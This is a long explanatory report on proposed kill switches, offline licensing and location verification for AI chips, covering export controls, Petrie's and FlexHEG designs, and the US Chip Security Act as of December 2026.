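# Hardware kill switches for AI chips: legitimacy and circumvention

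## How a chip can be made to report on itself or stop working

A hardware kill switch lets someone other than an AI chip's owner disable the chip or reduce its performance. The mechanism can be in the chip itself or in its startup software. No chipmaker has acknowledged selling an AI chip that contains one. Related proposals would also have chips report their identity and location. Interest in all these mechanisms has grown because the United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China but has little ability to track chips after they are sold.

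An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A handful of firms, mostly in the United States and allied countries, design and make them. People who want rules for AI look to the hardware mainly because a chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm and send it round the world.

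Firmware is the low-level software that a device runs as soon as it has power, before any of the owner's programs. It controls how the hardware behaves, so new firmware can change what a chip does without changing the hardware. Every other security check in the chip depends on the root of trust, a small piece of hardware that usually holds a secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on a report from the research institute RAND, describes how this works in the H100. Nvidia fuses keys onto the GPU at manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature each time it starts. Nvidia designed these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines without trusting one another, not to resist an owner who attacks the chip with laboratory equipment.

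### A signed challenge and response

Nearly every proposal relies on the same short exchange, which uses digital signatures. A signer makes signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A signature is valid for only one message, so the check fails if even one digit of the message changes. When a chip must identify itself, the exchange works as follows.

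1. An outsider's server picks a fresh random number, long enough that it will in practice never come up twice, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip joins that number to a statement about itself, such as its identity and firmware version, and signs the whole with its private key.
3. The server checks the signature with the chip's public key, and checks that the number inside is the one it has just sent.

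Given a random number *n*, a statement *m*, a private key *s* and a public key *p*, the chip computes σ = Sign(*s*, *n*‖*m*), and the server checks whether Verify(*p*, *n*‖*m*, σ) holds. The signed statement is called an attestation. Without the random number, someone could record one valid answer and reuse it forever, even after the chip had been moved.

The server still relies on the manufacturer to vouch that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Engineers therefore separate three roles, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) takes from the internet's standards body: the attester makes the statement, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. A chip in a Malaysian data centre might be the attester, a service run by Nvidia the verifier, and the US Commerce Department the relying party. Nvidia already runs such a service for its own GPUs. The department would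 then be trusting Nvidia both to vouch for the keys and to check the statements. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A valid signature also doesn't reveal who is renting the chip.

The same exchange can be reversed to make a lock. The chip produces the random number, an outside authority signs a permission that includes it, and the chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built in. Because the number is new and specific to that chip, nobody can reuse an old permission or one meant for another chip. The chip then runs until the permission expires. This is called offline licensing because the chip enforces the limit itself, without contacting a network. *Resourced Authority* (2026) notes that the limit has to be in something hardware can count, such as operations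 performed or running time, and places the real authority in the key that signs the licences. The key holder can let chips run by signing licences, or stop them without sending a command by declining to sign again.

### Four powers over a chip

These exchanges can give an outsider four powers, each stronger than the one before: to identify a chip, locate it, limit its performance, and stop it. These powers are at very different stages of development. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to grade how close an invention is to working. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering effort but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts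 without a clear path to being built. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

| Power | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Near-term, building on commercial security features; requires R&D if it must withstand a hostile state | In use |
| Proving location | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | In use on some chips; no US law requires it |
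| Limiting performance | Requires R&D; on-chip limits on networking are speculative | On paper |
| Stopping the chip | Requires R&D; politically, remote disablement is speculative | On paper |

Proof of identity is the signed exchange just described. Cloud companies use it to show customers that a machine is genuine and runs the software it should.

Proof of location also times the chip's reply to a challenge from a "landmark" server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip can be no further from the server than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, or within about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre, where light is slower. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald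 as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. A slow network makes a chip look more distant than it is, so a late reply is only a reason to investigate. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept inspections or a company's own attestations, as well as timing, as ways to check a chip's location, and in mid-November 2026 it was still being considered for the Senate's defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove their chips' identity and location, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push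 aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

The third power lets an outsider control a chip rather than only watch it. In the RAND scheme that Ansari summarises, a GPU whose licence had run out would drop to 1% of its computational performance. A modest commercial precedent is "Intel On Demand", through which Intel switches on processor features for customers who pay for them. Another proposal would leave each chip's computing speed unchanged but limit its links to chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second, since training a large model takes many chips in constant communication. Ansari doubts that this limit would remain effective, because methods of training over slow connections keep improving.

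The same kind of licence can impose a harsher penalty by stopping the chip completely. One design, the embedded off-switch, would place thousands of small locks across the chip, each needing regular permission to keep working. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, a total of five and a half to eight years.

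The gap between watching and controlling is also where much of the political suspicion gathers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, foresaw that regulators might one day use location data to throttle or lock misplaced chips remotely. The Chip Security Act goes the other way. Its text, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes in the bill's defence, rules out reading it as a requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A separate "kill switch" bill of July 2026, which James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, described, concerns AI models that cost $100 million or more to train. It would have the government order a model throttled or shut down, and is not about chips.)

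### Tethered devices

Someone other than the owner can already control some products, as would be the case with AI chips that have kill switches. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "tethered appliances" for products, such as phones, game consoles and video recorders, that are hard for users to tinker with but easy for the vendor to change remotely, long after the sale. More broadly, a tethered device is any product that its maker or another party can still change or disable after it is sold. Zittrain thought this changed ownership itself, making such products "contingent" and "rented instead of owned, even if one pays up front".

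Zittrain's leading example is a patent case in which a Texas jury found that the satellite-television company EchoStar had infringed patents of TiVo, which made digital video recorders. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units already with customers. The order covered millions of boxes. They regularly contacted EchoStar for updates, so the company could have complied by loading a disabling update onto its own server. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold pending appeal and EchoStar had not disabled any recorders.

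EchoStar kept a remote connection to its boxes for its own convenience, and a court later used that connection to enforce a patent judgment. This suggests that a chip maker's stated purpose for a remote function is a poor guide to who may later direct its use. By comparison, makers have fairly weak remote control over today's AI chips. Only the maker can sign new firmware, but a data-centre operator ordinarily decides when to install it. Offline licensing would give the maker much tighter control, because a chip would soon stop working unless its owner renewed the licence.

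### Circumvention, diversion and legitimacy

People can defeat a control on chips by circumvention or diversion. Circumvention means defeating a lock in the device itself. American copyright law forbids one kind of circumvention. Under the statute reprinted in Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. Lawyers call such locks technological protection measures. Diversion means moving chips to a forbidden place or user without tampering with any lock, for instance by selling them to a front company that ships them on.

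Export controls have a known problem with diversion, which is hard to avoid while the chips have no lock. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at the start of December 2026, after eleven hours of questioning in Congress, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. A location check can help detect diversion. A lock tied to location would go further, because a smuggler who got the chips across a border would also have to circumvent the lock.

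How hard people try to get round a control depends partly on whether they accept it as legitimate. "Legitimacy" can mean that the people subject to a control believe its holder has the right to use it, which surveys or patterns of compliance can reveal. It can also mean that the holder really has that right, whatever anyone thinks, which only moral argument can settle. A control can easily be legitimate in one sense and not the other. A licensing scheme might be morally justified because it averts a disaster, while buyers across Asia despise it because Washington alone holds the key. Phone owners may also accept a lock without a thought when its holder has done nothing to earn the right to use it. Belief is the sense that matters for forecasting evasion, so "legitimacy" is best kept for that, and "moral justification" for the other sense.

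### Five positions and where they part

Advocates of a shut-off argue that if a chip only reports violations, the violator can keep using it, and that rival states will trust an agreement on AI more readily if the hardware enforces it. Advocates of location checks alone reply that finding diverted chips gives investigators leads and costs smugglers money, without giving anyone the power to disable a customer's machine. Opponents of any remote control, most prominently Nvidia, answer that hackers could exploit any access built for the authorities, which is why the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Defenders of ownership say that whoever has paid for a machine should decide what it does, and that a buyer is in effect only leasing it if someone else can tighten its restrictions later. Governments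 that import chips object that a country cannot safely run its economy on hardware that a foreign government can switch off.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer. Do locks hold when the attacker owns the device and has years to work on it? If they don't hold on their own, what does law add, given that anti-circumvention statutes protect copyrighted works and legislators wrote them with films and software in mind? Can evaders get the computing power they want without breaking any locks? Who decides when a chip stops: the maker, one government, several governments together, or a court?

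## The case for building a shut-off into AI chips

Export law takes effect when a chip is sold. After that, a government can punish an exporter or send an inspector only if it learns that a chip has been stolen or smuggled, and the inspector needs permission to enter the country where the chip is. Advocates of a shut-off want a control built into the chip itself, so that a stolen or smuggled chip would stop working after a while, wherever it was, without anyone having to find it.

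Advocates also worry that the risks of AI may change faster than governments can change the rules on chip sales. James Petrie, the researcher who has published the most detailed designs for a shut-off, gives an example in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make bioweapons. By then, companies around the world would already own the chips needed to do the same, and most would have bought them lawfully. New limits on sales would not affect those chips, but if the chips needed a regulator's regular permission to run, the regulator could stop them by withholding it.

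### From export enforcement to a global pause

In 2024 the case was mostly about trade. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both published reports on hardware controls that January. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that export controls had to be far-reaching to work, but that such controls hurt American chip firms and risked alienating partner countries, while smuggling continued anyway. If a chip would run only for approved users, the US government could restrict particular users instead of whole countries. CNAS thus proposed this control partly to keep foreign markets open to American companies. The RAND report had a similar aim, and its subtitle referred to technical solutions "to exempt items" from export controls.

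CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they built the security features, because most of the research would have to happen inside those firms. In a December working paper, CNAS (2024) repeated the offer in another form, proposing that new restrictions not apply to exported hardware with the features the department specified. CNAS's "operating licence" would mainly be useful against an owner who had acquired a chip in breach of export rules, or a user who refused a legally required check. CNAS denied that any of this needed secret monitoring or back doors.

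In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a much larger system, the Compute Pause Button, which would prevent anyone from training an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computation. They prefer to limit computation because it is easy to measure before training starts, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a quota of operations. It could normally renew the quota automatically, but could refuse if the chip moved to a prohibited country or passed to a forbidden user, or if the risks had grown too great.

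Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual route to an international system. Under the proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified its regulation of AI. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, then add random audits, and rely on features of the chips themselves only in a third phase.

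CNAS wants to stop chip owners who have broken export rules, while the pause proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would also stop owners who have broken none. But the same mechanism gives the key holder both powers. In Petrie's earlier paper, a regulator could refuse licences for chips that an inspection found missing, and could delay everyone's licences if an AI system turned out to be very dangerous. A buyer who would accept export enforcement therefore also has to consider the possibility of a pause.

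### A permission that runs out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing. It needs only new firmware if the chip already has some fairly common security features, as Nvidia's H100 appears to. It would work as follows.

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of the chips. A web form or even an email would do, so the chips themselves need no internet connection.
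2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file gives the chip's identity, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer) for which the chip may run.
3. The chip checks the signature using the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the identity is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
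4. The chip records the serial number, so that the same licence can't count twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance. It then runs normally.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it does no more computation.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. The firmware wouldn't need to identify what the chip was working on, so Petrie thought it would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish one kind of work from another.

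An AI chip can be built to stop working unless the key holder keeps renewing its licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding down. The owner has to keep going back to the key holder for renewals, so the key holder doesn't have to search for the owner. An "off" signal, by contrast, works only if it reaches the chip. A smuggler can keep the chip off the internet and inside a shielded building, and the key holder may not know which building.

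Even so, a licence lapses only if the key holder knows to refuse the next one. The victim of a theft will report it, but a front company that has secretly moved its chips abroad can keep applying for licences. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips "would require false license applications" and recommends unannounced inspections. Offline licensing would force smugglers to repeat their deception every week or so, rather than only once at the border, which makes smuggling riskier but doesn't expose it. Some proposals therefore combine the lock with a location check. Ansari describes one, called region locking, in which a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is.

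### Thousands of small locks

Firmware enforces the licence at only a few points in the chip, and Petrie accepts that a determined owner with the right equipment might defeat it there. The 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, uses thousands of locks instead. Petrie calls them security blocks, and each performs some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block also keeps its own allowance, which

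- starts at zero whenever the chip powers on;
- rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence;
- falls by one with each operation that the block allows;
- stops the block's share of the work when it reaches zero.

Each licence must be issued for a new random number from the block, so owners can't store licences in advance, which they could do with the firmware version.

Petrie estimates the size of a block from published circuits. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate that is 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100:

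10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors, and it is also the share of its area if the blocks are packed as tightly as everything else. The space the blocks take up is a smaller problem than fitting them into an already crowded layout and sending the random numbers out of the data centre. Petrie puts that traffic at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, which is about right for a chip with a thousand blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit numbers, it would be 160 kilobytes. Both amounts are tiny, but the operator of a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet may not want any unreadable data going out.

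In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time, while the attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of independent security blocks reverse this. Suppose an attacker could disable any one block, without harming the chip, 999 times out of 1,000. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. A single flaw common to all the blocks would invalidate that calculation, so Petrie would mix several block designs in one chip. Petrie also says at one point that the attacker would need to disable only "the majority" of the blocks. If so, the attacker in this example would nearly always succeed, and the extra blocks would add work without making success unlikely.

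The labour that tampering requires may be enough of a deterrent, since Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and someone who freed a handful of chips at great expense would gain little. All these designs aim to make tampering at scale too costly rather than impossible. The redundant blocks could also cause faults for lawful owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that spoiled the chip's work, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would be faulty. Petrie expects chip firms to manage these faults as they manage faults in other standard components.

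### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts seven days. If the key holder stops renewing a diverted chip's licence, the chip can run for at most seven more days. But if the key holder's service fails for longer than a week, every lawful chip stops too. The licence length sets both limits, so shortening it to stop diverted chips sooner also shortens the outage that lawful users can survive.

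The damage from a shorter outage depends partly on when owners renew. If they wait until each licence expires, and the expiry dates are spread evenly through the week, a three-day outage stops three-sevenths of all chips, or 43%. If they renew every day, so that they always have nearly a week left, it stops almost none. The exceptions are chips that lose power, because in the embedded design a chip's allowance returns to zero when it switches off. A data centre that had a power cut during the outage couldn't restart until the key holder was back. The same rule prevents a thief from using a stolen chip's remaining allowance, since the chip has to be unplugged to be taken away. Only someone who keeps the chip running where it is, such as a company whose permission the regulator has withdrawn, can use the full seven days.

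Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with new ones delivered in emergencies by satellite link or by couriers carrying storage devices. A week's delay seems tolerable for a pause on training, because the largest training runs take months, but it would be a long wait if the danger came from a model already running. Limited memory on existing chips might also force regulators to choose longer licences. In a 2024 paper, Petrie guesses that a chip may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences, and five years of weekly licences would come to 260.

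Permanently losing the signing keys would be the worst outage, since no chip could ever get another licence. To guard against this, Petrie would store encrypted copies of the keys in several places. A thief with the keys could license any chip, and Petrie would reduce that risk by requiring several parties to sign.

### A sealed supervisor, or counters already on the chip

A rival design, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG), could in principle distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, which an off-switch can't do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a "guarantee processor" that can make checkable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. The manufacturer would seal this second processor in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip, where it could monitor every instruction and all the data going in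 or out.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. A rule might limit the size of a computation or require a licence. To apply a limit across many chips, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its partial results, recording how much computation had gone into them. Adding up the receipts would give the total for a whole training run. Petrie's security blocks, by contrast, each count only their own operations.

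The designers have rival governments in mind as users. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) promises a fully open-source design that all parties could audit and that would resist tampering even by a state. This standard is very demanding, but according to Ansari, the designers are confident that "some variant" is feasible, though they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

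The cheapest approach would reuse counters already built into the chips. An H100 has them for operations, memory accesses and power consumption, and RAND's researchers suggested adding logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a maximum set in a licence. However, Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them.

| Design | What it can limit | Strength | Weakness |
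|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security blocks | How long each chip runs | No single part whose failure opens the lock | Blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no sealed boundary |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Size and type of computation, across many chips | One small unit is easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
| Existing performance counters | Amount of computation on each chip | Lowest cost, because the circuits exist | Weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, in Ansari's judgement |

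Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep the sealed processor for international agreements. Petrie's blocks seem best suited to cases between these, where the owner may be hostile but the key holder only needs to switch chips on or off. They place the fewest demands on the hardware for the protection they offer, because they work without identifying what the chip is doing.

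### What exists, and how long the rest would take

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which offers extra processor features for a fee, as a precedent for selling chips with locks in them. It shows that a chipmaker can sell data centres a finished processor with some functions locked and unlock them later. But Intel's customers had a working processor even without the extras, and could pay for them if they wanted them. A licence lock on an AI chip would disable the whole product, often for people with no lawful way to restore it. Intel's experience is therefore little evidence of how well a lock would withstand those people's attempts to break it.

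Ansari found no working prototype of an AI chip with such a lock. The nearest thing was a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and the startup Mithril Security. According to Wired (2024), they used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, so the lock applied to the model rather than the processor.

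The estimate of five and a half to eight years for development and deployment comes from CNAS's January 2024 report. On that timeline, a project that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. The four years allowed for deployment look reasonable. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace held for four years, the chips in use at the start would supply less than 4% of the total at the end.

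The lock may come too late for those who want it most urgently. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, several years before secure locks could be widespread. Ansari adds that the leverage may not last, because advanced chipmaking could spread to more countries while engineers are still developing the hardware.

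The usual proposal is to start with firmware. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware lock could be ready within a year, and that it could cover chips already sold if governments made the update a condition of buying more. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low. CNAS also proposed starting with firmware, on chips going to places where diversion was likely, and then making chips on which any tampering would leave permanent marks. Only later generations would be fully tamper-proof. The lock's main attraction is that it works where inspectors can't go, but for the first several years it would depend on inspections, because marks on a chip are useful only if an inspector can look for them.

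Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips, has wanted a lock of this kind since at least 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published on 5 May, reported that he planned a bill to track chips and, which was technically harder, to prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. Eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act ten days later. As Reuters (2025) described it, the bill required location verification but no longer included the lock.

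Foster returned to the idea in November 2026. Newsroom America, summarising an interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If the licence were checked only then, a chip that passed could run indefinitely, which would make the bill weaker than Petrie's designs. To stop chips already in use, the licence would also need an expiry date.

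## The case for checking where chips are without being able to stop them

A secure licence lock for AI chips is years away, but a location check needs only software. Nvidia already runs one. People who want the check without the lock expect it to catch smugglers and also allow more exports.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, thinks the US government has two bad options. It can block sales to every country where smuggling is likely, which pushes honest buyers there towards Chinese suppliers, or it can allow the sales and accept that smugglers will take some of the chips. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. If officials could confirm that chips sold to Malaysia, for example, were still there, they could approve more sales to the country. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705,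 Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, argues more simply that checks would make the existing export controls work better.

Location checks could deter smuggling even though smuggled chips would keep working, because they would expose it sooner. An exporter today may not learn for months that a customer was a front. With weekly checks, a stolen shipment would miss its next one within days, and investigators would know who had it last. The final user in China would lose nothing, but exposure would threaten the firms that supply them, mainly distributors and cloud companies that want to buy again or that have staff and assets within reach of a friendly court. A shell company set up for a single deal has much less to lose, so location checks would probably do more to stop repeat smuggling through established firms than one-off frauds.

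### Measuring distance by delay

The usual check, a "ping", times a chip's signed reply to a server. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if a chip connected by fibre replies after 4 milliseconds, it can be no further away than

200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres

and each extra millisecond adds another 100 kilometres.

Whether 400 kilometres is precise enough depends on how near the border is. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fibre. Even a slow reply of 12 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would show that a chip wasn't in Hainan. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, because the border is only about 140 kilometres away and a 400-kilometre circle around the city includes Nanning, a large Chinese city. A server in Hanoi would need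 a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds.

Real networks are slower than in this calculation, because cables bend and equipment takes time to pass messages on. Suppose a chip is 100 kilometres from the server in a straight line but 150 by cable, and routers and signing add half a millisecond. The signal spends 1.5 milliseconds travelling there and back, so the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 200 kilometres. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

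The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that the method is accurate to about 50 miles. CSET's estimate is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Achieving 20 miles (32 kilometres) with a single server would require a round trip of no more than 0.32 milliseconds, so the server would have to be very close to the data centre. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres across the road from each other.

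### What a location cannot show

The biggest gap is that a location check can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every check because it has never moved. A new Commerce Department rule deals with remote access separately. The chip could also change owners without leaving the building.

Campaigners present this lack of information as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises that the software would not reveal which models a chip was training, what data it was processing or what computations it was running. That is a fair answer to customers who fear spying, but it also limits the check. To catch a banned customer renting chips remotely, an inspector would need information about the chips' users, which cloud companies and their customers least want to hand over. A location check this private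 must therefore leave remote use to other rules.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, unplugged or in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet. The check works well for clearing chips that do respond, but someone has to inspect the rest in person.

### The Chip Security Act

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor. The Senate version dates from a week earlier, according to LegiPlex's *Chip Security Act*. The original House text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export.

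The bill has changed a great deal since. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the vote tracker wtfvote.us. In late June, Huizenga offered a further revision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year, after a study lasting up to 210 days |
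| Accepted methods | Location verification, by any feasible technique | Audits, company attestations, pings, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Reporting | Exporters must report credible information that a chip has moved or that someone has tampered with it | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be |
| Study of further mechanisms | Must cover checking workloads and altering illicitly acquired chips | Must cover preventing tampering; those two items are gone |
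| If Commerce judges a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |
| Kill switches | No mention | The Act does not direct Commerce to require one |

Under the June text, a company could comply without any new technology in its chips by sending auditors to count them. An American cloud company with data centres abroad could instead attest that all its chips were accounted for, provided it kept continuous control of them, including during repair and disposal. Both methods also give data centres that stay off the internet a way to comply. The ping is the third listed method, and Commerce could set different methods for different regions and companies.

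The requirement would apply only to data-centre chips going abroad. It would exempt central processors, most networking chips, and factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Act doesn't direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware, so it is unlikely to produce the tamper-resistant location proofs that Ansari thought still needed research. Commerce could waive the rules altogether if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, foreign chips were plentiful, and its other powers had not solved the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures.

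In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds two faults in the committee's version, while disclaiming any legal expertise. First, it asks for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be a surprise, which inspectors need to catch anyone who can prepare for a visit. This is a good point, and the June text kept the word "periodic". Second, the timetable is slow. If the Act became law this month, the first checks would be due in December 2027. The study of further mechanisms would follow a year later, and any new requirement based on it could arrive as late as December 2030.

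The reporting rule also became weaker between March and June. The committee's text required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks, but in the June text the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, the Act would not require a company to tell anyone when it learns that its chips have stopped responding.

The promise of easier exports is even weaker. Both versions require Commerce to send Congress recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that have security mechanisms, but neither requires it to relax them. A U.S. House draft from July 2025 suggested faster licence processing for chips with better mechanisms, while the June text mentions only unspecified "incentives". Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would therefore be accepting location checks with no guarantee of easier exports.

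The Act's passage now depends on the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip export bills to the NDAA, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

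Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence package. Also on 3 December, Jensen Huang repeated his admission about smuggling in public, before Scott's committee (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). As of 4 December, the package's final text wasn't out and neither chamber had voted on it. The Chip Security Act will probably become law within weeks, but its wording could differ from the June version.

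### Whether it can be done, and what Nvidia already does

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, has said that the tracking the bill calls for may not be feasible. But Bill Foster says Nvidia, the largest of those companies, privately told him the requirements were technically achievable, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. That remark is less surprising given that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

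The two positions are compatible, because an engineer can think a ping is easy to build and still doubt that it would work reliably in thousands of data centres with different networks, firewalls and owners. Trade associations have asked that someone first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale". Campaigners answer that this demand is circular, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. They have a point, but a trial wouldn't need a law, since Nvidia could run one with its own customers and has more or less done so.

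In December 2025 Nvidia announced the free monitoring software now called Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for data-centre operators. It later made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's stated aim is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

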